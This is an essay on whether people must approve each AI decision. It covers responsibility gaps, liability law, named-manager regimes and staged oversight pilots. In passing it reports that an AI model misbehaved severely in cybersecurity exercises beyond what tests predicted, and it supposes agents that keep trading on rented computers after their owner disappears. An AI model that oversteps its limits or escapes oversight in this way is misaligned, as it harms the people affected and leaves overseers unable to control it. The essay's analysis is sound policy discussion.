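Competition may lead companies to drop even a restriction that makes an AI safer, since agents are faster and often more useful. Gwern uses Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process can save no more than the time that part takes. Suppose an AI needs one minute to prepare a decision and a person needs nine to approve it. A faster AI would cut the total by at most 10%, but removing the person would make the process ten times as fast. If the AI later needs only six seconds, removing the person would make the process 91 times as fast. The faster the AI becomes, the more a company gains by removing the reviewer.

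Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. An agent can always decline to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool. That assumes the agent learns when not to act, which Mythos 5 had not. Even if agents do perform better, they aren't necessarily safer.

Gwern's economic prediction has held up well. *Aren’t AIs just tools?* notes that AI companies are building agents because users want them and it makes business sense, and many developers have switched off their coding agents' approval prompts. Bengio and colleagues agree that competition favours more autonomous systems, and they see global coordination as the only solution. They hope countries will agree on rules more easily if a safer kind of AI can provide many of the same benefits.

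Competition is a reason to doubt that voluntary restrictions will last, but it doesn't make them less safe. It is also a reason to restrict as little as possible. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions at one second each, and each approval takes 30 seconds. The job takes about 17 minutes without approvals and more than eight and a half hours if a person approves every action. If the person approves only the eight irreversible actions, it takes about 21 minutes. Eight in 1,000 is 0.8%, the share of irreversible actions that Anthropic estimated for its models in other companies' products. A company could accept an extra four minutes if it could identify those eight actions in advance.

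### Choosing what to restrict

Which actions to restrict depends on why they are being restricted. Suppose a health insurer's agent refuses claims and deletes old records. If the insurer wants to prevent harm, it might focus mainly on the deletions, keep backups, and let a second machine check routine refusals, as long as patients could get wrong ones reversed quickly. If it wants someone to be accountable, it would have a doctor decide every refusal, because patients can demand reasons for refusals, and it might let the agent delete records by itself. A doctor who reviews refusals well serves both purposes, but the insurer would judge her work differently for each.

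| | To prevent harm | To keep someone accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions need a check | Actions that could do severe or irreversible harm, or repeat one error many times | Decisions for which someone may demand reasons or compensation, even if they are easy to reverse |
| Who reviews them | Whoever catches the most serious errors with the fewest false overrides, which may be an expert, a member of the public or another machine | A named person with the authority to decide |
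| How often | Rarely enough for the reviewer to examine each case properly, with caps, backups and spot checks for the rest | Every time, so that each decision has someone to answer for it |
| What counts as success | Less total harm, including harm from delays and false overrides | Someone can explain the decision and bear its consequences, even if it turned out badly |

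## Can someone be held responsible without approving every decision?

For most purposes, someone can be held responsible for an AI's decisions without approving each one. A company can owe compensation for harm its AI causes even if nobody there approved the decision, and a manager can answer for choosing, testing and monitoring the AI. It is harder to find someone who deserves blame when an AI does something nobody could have foreseen. And if the harm is large enough, no company could pay for it.

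### The argument for a responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias imagined a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible for what the operating manual led her to expect, and the manufacturer is responsible for anything else. But this lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer could have predicted what it would do.

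Sparrow (2007) made a similar argument about war in *Killer Robots*. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers couldn't predict that decision, and the officer who sent the aircraft didn't make that decision. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it can't suffer.

Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
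2. Nobody who makes, owns or deploys a learning machine has that much control over what it decides.
3. The machine can't be responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm these machines do.

Sparrow argues that someone must be responsible for every death in war, partly because grieving relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. He concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical. Matthias thinks society can't do without learning machines, so morality and law will have to adapt.

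Neither Matthias nor Sparrow thinks human approval will solve the problem for long. Matthias points out that some machines exist because no expert is available, such as one that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas. Sparrow expects faster combat to push people out of the decision. He also doubts that a pilot is responsible for hitting a wrong target if a computer identified the aircraft as hostile. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado was in much the same position. If the argument is sound, human approval often fails to close the responsibility gap.

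*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to today's AI agents, on the grounds that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over them. But complete control is a demanding standard for responsibility. People blame a farmer who leaves the gate open, even though he doesn't have complete control over his bull.

### The choice to deploy

The farmer's case suggests the most common reply, that people who deploy a machine do have enough control. Himmelreich (2019) argues that commanders control whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, and can be morally responsible because they are in command. Wood (2024) argues that some human is almost always responsible for deploying a weapon and for what follows. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks for responsibility in the whole chain of command instead of a single officer.

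Suppose a bank manager switches on an AI that blocks 50 payments a day, knowing from tests that one block in ten is a mistake. She can't tell whose payments it will wrongly block tomorrow, but she knows there will be about five, and she could have left it switched off. It seems fair to hold her responsible for those mistakes.

Sparrow accepts this reasoning for artillery, since an officer who orders a barrage knows that some shells will stray. He thinks holding the officer responsible becomes unfair once a weapon really chooses its own targets, and compares such weapons to child soldiers. A commander doesn't fully control what children do in battle, but the children aren't fully responsible for it either. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) rejects as incoherent the idea of a machine that makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them. Child soldiers suggest that something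 like it is possible. But they are an awkward example for Sparrow because most people would blame the adult who sent them.

The reply is weaker when the harm is unexpected. Based on its tests, Anthropic did not expect Claude Mythos 5 to misbehave as severely as it did in the cybersecurity exercises. Someone who deploys an AI after careful testing is responsible for taking a risk, which is less serious than knowingly causing the resulting harm.

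Refusing to deploy an AI can also need justification. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) argues that a commander may be morally compromised by rejecting an AI that could reasonably be expected to reduce civilian deaths. If so, insisting on human approval doesn't free the commander from blame.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, accept that responsibility requires control but deny that control means deciding each case. They propose two conditions a system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

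The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs illustrates how a system can fail this condition. It did well, but only because most of the wolves were standing in snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. Similarly, an AI that proposes doses of a blood thinner could score well in tests without taking account of kidney disease. To meet the condition, it would have to lower the dose when a patient's kidneys were failing, including for patients unlike those in its tests.

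The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and how it might affect the world. She must also be able to see that others may legitimately blame her for those effects. Her responsibility can rest on an earlier choice, as a drunk driver's rests on the decision to drink. In a hospital, she might be the chief pharmacist who chose the AI, provided she had seen its test results and could withdraw it.

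A doctor who approves thirty doses within seconds is in the loop, but she may not understand the AI well enough to satisfy the tracing condition, and her presence doesn't make the AI detect kidney disease. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that being in the loop isn't enough. They also reject the claim that a person must always approve each attack. But they doubt that the weapons of their day could meet the tracking condition on a real battlefield, where it can be unclear whether a civilian has joined the fighting.

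So their theory is better understood as advice on how to avoid creating a responsibility gap than as proof that such gaps are impossible. It leaves difficult questions open, such as how reliable a system has to be and whose reasons it should follow. They accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals.

### Making the company pay

A third reply is that responsibility doesn't require control, at least for compensation. Under strict liability, a company must pay for certain kinds of harm even if it took reasonable care. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that this requires only a fairly simple causal connection to the harm, while criminal guilt usually requires knowledge and intention. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. The law could still decide who pays for the executive's lost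 deal even if nobody was at fault.

One alternative is to make the machine itself liable. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for paying for any damage they cause. The danger is that the robot would have no money and its maker would use the robot's legal status to avoid liability.

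Something similar happened with the International Tin Council, an organisation that several governments set up to control the price of tin. When the price collapsed in 1985, the Council couldn't pay its debts. English courts refused to make the governments pay, because the Council was a separate legal person. A patient whose only claim was against a dosing robot with no money would be no better off than the Council's creditors. Holding an existing company liable avoids this problem.

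Holding a company responsible for an AI agent's decisions works only if the company can be found. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that the search for a responsible owner may be futile for some agents. For instance, an agent might keep trading on rented computers after the person who launched it has disappeared. One precaution would be to let an agent hold money only if an identifiable person or company has registered and insured the agent.

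### Britain's driverless cars

An arrangement that replaces approval of every decision has to settle who pays the victim, who explains what went wrong, and who can prevent it from happening again. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles more of these questions than most such arrangements.

Before a car can legally drive itself, a company must take responsibility for how it drives. The government must set safety principles aimed at making these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for the way it drives. She must still take over if the car signals her to and gives her enough time.

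Under a law from 2018, the car's insurer normally compensates the victim of a crash and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't first have to prove that the software was defective. Government inspectors can investigate what happened without assigning blame, as air accident investigators do. The regulator can fine the company, order it to put things right, or suspend its authorisation. The company must also name an individual who is responsible for the safety information it gives the government, and falsifying or withholding that information can be a crime.

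That person doesn't approve any turns or lane changes. She is responsible for whether the company tells the truth about its cars, which she can realistically control.

A car like the Tesla in Key Largo, which needs a driver to watch the road, wouldn't qualify as self-driving, so its driver would keep her ordinary responsibilities and the problems of supervised automation would remain. But the Act restricts marketing that could mislead drivers into thinking such a car can drive itself. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how well it will work.

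### New rules for suing AI companies

The European Union's new product liability directive covers AI more broadly by treating software as a product. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. If a defect injures someone, damages their property or destroys personal data, the manufacturer must pay even if it was careful.

The directive addresses several problems that the patient in the dosing example would otherwise face. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that proving her case would be excessively difficult, she need only show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused her injury, for the court to be able to presume it. While the manufacturer still controls the product, it also remains liable for defects that arise from its updates or from what the product learns. This partly answers Matthias,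 although the stranded executive would get nothing because his loss was purely financial.

A doctor's approval also protects the manufacturer less. If the defect and the doctor's carelessness both contributed to the overdose, the patient can claim her full loss from the manufacturer, which may then seek a contribution from the doctor or the hospital. But a manufacturer can usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, so some gap in liability remains for the unforeseeable failures that worry Matthias, unless a country closes it.

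California has taken a narrower approach. Since January 2026, Assembly Bill 316 has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that someone else was partly to blame. A company that expects lawsuits therefore still has a reason to keep a doctor in the loop, because it can argue that the doctor should have noticed the problem.

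Both laws are mainly about payment. A lawsuit may force a company to explain itself, but many cases settle before that happens. Losing a case also doesn't directly oblige a company to correct its product, though it would be foolish to keep paying for the same defect.

### A named manager

British banking rules can hold one person responsible for a whole system. Since 2016, banks have had to name a senior manager for each important area of their business. When a bank breaks the rules in one of these areas, regulators can fine or ban the manager if she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

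Regulators have held an executive responsible for his part in a computer failure. In April 2018, TSB moved millions of customers' records to a new system, and many of them couldn't use their accounts properly for weeks. TSB paid £32.7 million in compensation, and regulators fined it £48.65 million. In 2023 they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He hadn't approved each failed transaction, but the regulator faulted him for not making sure that the bank properly supervised the supplier that built and ran the system.

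Abarca could have demanded better evidence from the supplier or argued for a delay, while a clerk watching payments fail could have done neither. Personal accountability is more likely to prevent harm when it falls on someone who has that kind of power and knows years in advance that she will be held accountable.

It is less clear what reasonable steps would mean for an AI. The law firm Slaughter and May highlights a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in which only a third of respondents said they fully understood the AI they had implemented. It also notes that in 2024 the Bank hinted at possible guidance on what regulators would expect of senior management. Without such guidance, a cautious manager might protect herself by adding human approvals that look responsible but catch few errors.

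### Breeden on AI agents in finance

On 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a European Central Bank forum that relying on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes is "unlikely to be realistic". In a Reuters report, Seers (2026) called the speech a potential change of approach, because the Bank had insisted for years that its existing rules were sufficient.

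In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) expects finance to become more autonomous, larger in scale and faster. For now, trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, and shopping agents mostly recommend purchases that people make themselves. But companies are working to automate the purchase too, so that a customer could tell an agent to "refill my fridge" and leave it to pay.

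Approving every purchase would defeat the point of that service. In trading, Breeden warns that agents may respond in similar ways to the same event and make a market panic worse. No reviewer could solve this problem by looking at one action at a time, because each sale might look sensible on its own even as thousands of them caused a crash.

Her suggestions for trading therefore concern the whole market. The Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank on simulations to learn which features of agents make them follow one another. Breeden also asks whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives, and whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading if faulty AI caused a meltdown.

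An emergency stop can do harm too. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), some industry members worry that a kill switch used to shut down a faulty system might also block payments across the financial system. They also point out that agents may act too quickly for people to decide when to use one. An automatic circuit breaker with preset limits would help with the speed, but someone would have to test what else it stopped.

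For payments, Breeden mostly raises questions. How does a customer consent to a series of purchases? Who pays if the agent buys the wrong thing or a fraudster tricks it? Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, shows how difficult consent can be. In his example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. She has authorised the goal, but it isn't clear which methods the agent may use, or whether it may hire other agents to help. Kolt doubts that ordinary monitoring and penalties will work well on agents that act very fast for reasons nobody can interpret.

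Breeden concludes that finance may need more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability, but she doesn't propose any. Six days earlier, in his speech *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, FCA chief executive Rathi (2026) insisted that accountability for regulated activities and their outcomes must remain clear as agents begin to make transactions. According to Risk.net's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, regulators consider checking individual outputs inadequate and want firms to assign responsibility for the whole process. This approach resembles the regime under which Abarca paid his fine.

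### A developer that stands behind its diagnoses

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised an AI that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. It gives its result without a specialist interpreting the images, so a family doctor's clinic can use it. Its developer, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the AI's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association holds that developers of autonomous medical AI should do the same.

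In the main trial, the AI detected 87% of patients with the disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it. If 200 of every 1,000 patients had the disease, the AI would miss about 26 of them and wrongly refer about 72 of the other 800. The company can estimate how many patients the AI will get wrong, though not which ones, and buy insurance accordingly.

This arrangement gives the developer a strong reason to improve the AI because, unlike the maker of the dosing AI, it can't leave doctors to pay most of the damages for mistakes it could have prevented. The developer may also see patterns across thousands of patients that no single clinic would notice.

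The promise covers only the diagnosis, so the clinic would still be at fault if it ignored a positive result or used the AI on unsuitable patients. A developer is also less likely to accept liability for a general assistant that might do almost anything than for a narrow task with a measured error rate.

### Earning autonomy in Utah

People can also supervise an AI closely at first and less closely as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes the stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the AI's decisions after it makes them. From then on, they check a sample each week. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments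 that patients apply to their skin.

At first, the human reviewer's checks protect each patient, but they also provide evidence of how often the AI is wrong. Sign-off is therefore a temporary test of the AI.

Reviewing prescriptions for 500 patients gives Utah useful but limited evidence. Suppose each patient gets one prescription and physicians find no mistakes in the first 100. If they would recognise every mistake, Utah could be 95% confident that the AI's error rate was below about 3%. If they still found none after 500 patients, that limit would fall to about 0.6%. But if physicians notice only 30% of mistakes, the limit after 500 patients would be about 2%. Planting some known errors would help Utah estimate how many mistakes physicians notice, and therefore which limit to use.

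Physicians would be slow to detect a new problem from the weekly samples. If an update made 1% of prescriptions wrong and physicians checked 20 a week, each week's sample would have only an 18% chance of containing a mistake. A delay of several weeks may be tolerable for acne creams but wouldn't be for blood thinners, so a similar pilot for blood thinners would need more patients at each stage, larger samples and a return to full review after every major update.

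### Responsibility before the system starts

Ben Green surveyed policies requiring human oversight and found little evidence to support them. He proposes replacing them with "institutional oversight." Before a government agency adopted an algorithm, it would have to justify using one for that decision at all. If it planned to rely on human reviewers, it would need evidence that they could do what it expected of them. The public could then examine this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

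Michigan and Australia might have avoided a lot of harm this way. Anyone who asked for evidence that averaging people's earnings was accurate could have found the flaw with a single example.

Green's proposal would slow down good systems as well as bad ones, and an agency could still produce impressive paperwork for a poor system. Advance approval also can't reveal everything that will go wrong in use, so the proposal would work better if approval were followed by something like Utah's stages.

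In *Humans Outside the Loop*, Tschider (2024) argues that, for private companies, the law should move liability from the people who supervise an AI to the people who build and manage it. The builders and managers choose its data and design, train it and test it, while the person in the loop often has no idea how it might fail. Tschider objects that people "have become the safety in otherwise unsafe systems", and that their presence can keep courts from examining whether the product was safe. Contracts make this worse by requiring users to supervise AI they can't understand. Tschider proposes combining regulation of design, testing and later reviews with a right for injured people to sue.

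This would put more of the cost on those who can fix the product, but it could go too far. If a hospital used the dosing AI on children after the maker warned that it was only for adults, the hospital should pay at least part of the damages. Otherwise the hospital would have less reason to be careful, and makers might refuse to sell useful products to anyone they couldn't watch closely.

### When a company's liability isn't enough

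Large companies can treat fines as an ordinary cost. If a safety test costs £10 million, and skipping it brings a one-in-five chance of a £20 million fine, the company saves £6 million on average by skipping it. The fine falls on shareholders, and perhaps on customers, while the executive who skipped the test may have left with a bonus. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* warns that responsibility can be spread so widely that it loses its effect. This is a good reason to combine company liability with penalties that are harder to absorb, such as the loss of a licence, and to hold named managers responsible, but not to blame a clerk who can't order the test.

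Some victims want a person to answer to them, and money from an insurer won't satisfy them. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) mentions the philosopher John Danaher's work on "retribution gaps", in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it. It also cites evidence that ordinary people spread responsibility across the humans and AI involved, so they may not always need a single culprit. A senior manager can meet the relatives, explain why the company used the AI and say what it has changed. If the company took reasonable care, there may be nobody the relatives could fairly punish. That is a real loss for them, but using an operator as a moral crumple zone, who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, would only punish the wrong person.

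Compensation also doesn't answer people who object to a machine making decisions about them at all. Someone who loses her welfare benefits may want to explain her situation to a person who can understand it, even if the machine makes fewer mistakes. This objection is strongest when a decision judges a person or changes her life, and very weak when a machine decides when to brake a car. A right to have a person decide the case afresh would meet much of the objection, if the right were easy to use and payments continued in the meantime. People who believe that a human should make every such decision from the start will not accept this substitute, and accident statistics can't refute their view.

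The most serious difficulty is harm that exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose a company worth £1 billion runs an AI with a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing £50 billion of damage. The expected harm is £50 million a year, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected liability is £1 million a year. It has no financial reason to spend £10 million a year removing the risk, even though everyone else would be much better off if it did.

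Compulsory insurance can narrow this gap. American nuclear power companies must carry insurance and, after a major accident, contribute to a shared fund. An insurer may also demand safer practices before it agrees to cover an AI. But no insurer could cover a collapse of the financial system, and nobody would be left to compensate after the kind of catastrophe Bengio and his colleagues fear. For risks like those, regulators have to impose limits before the AI acts.
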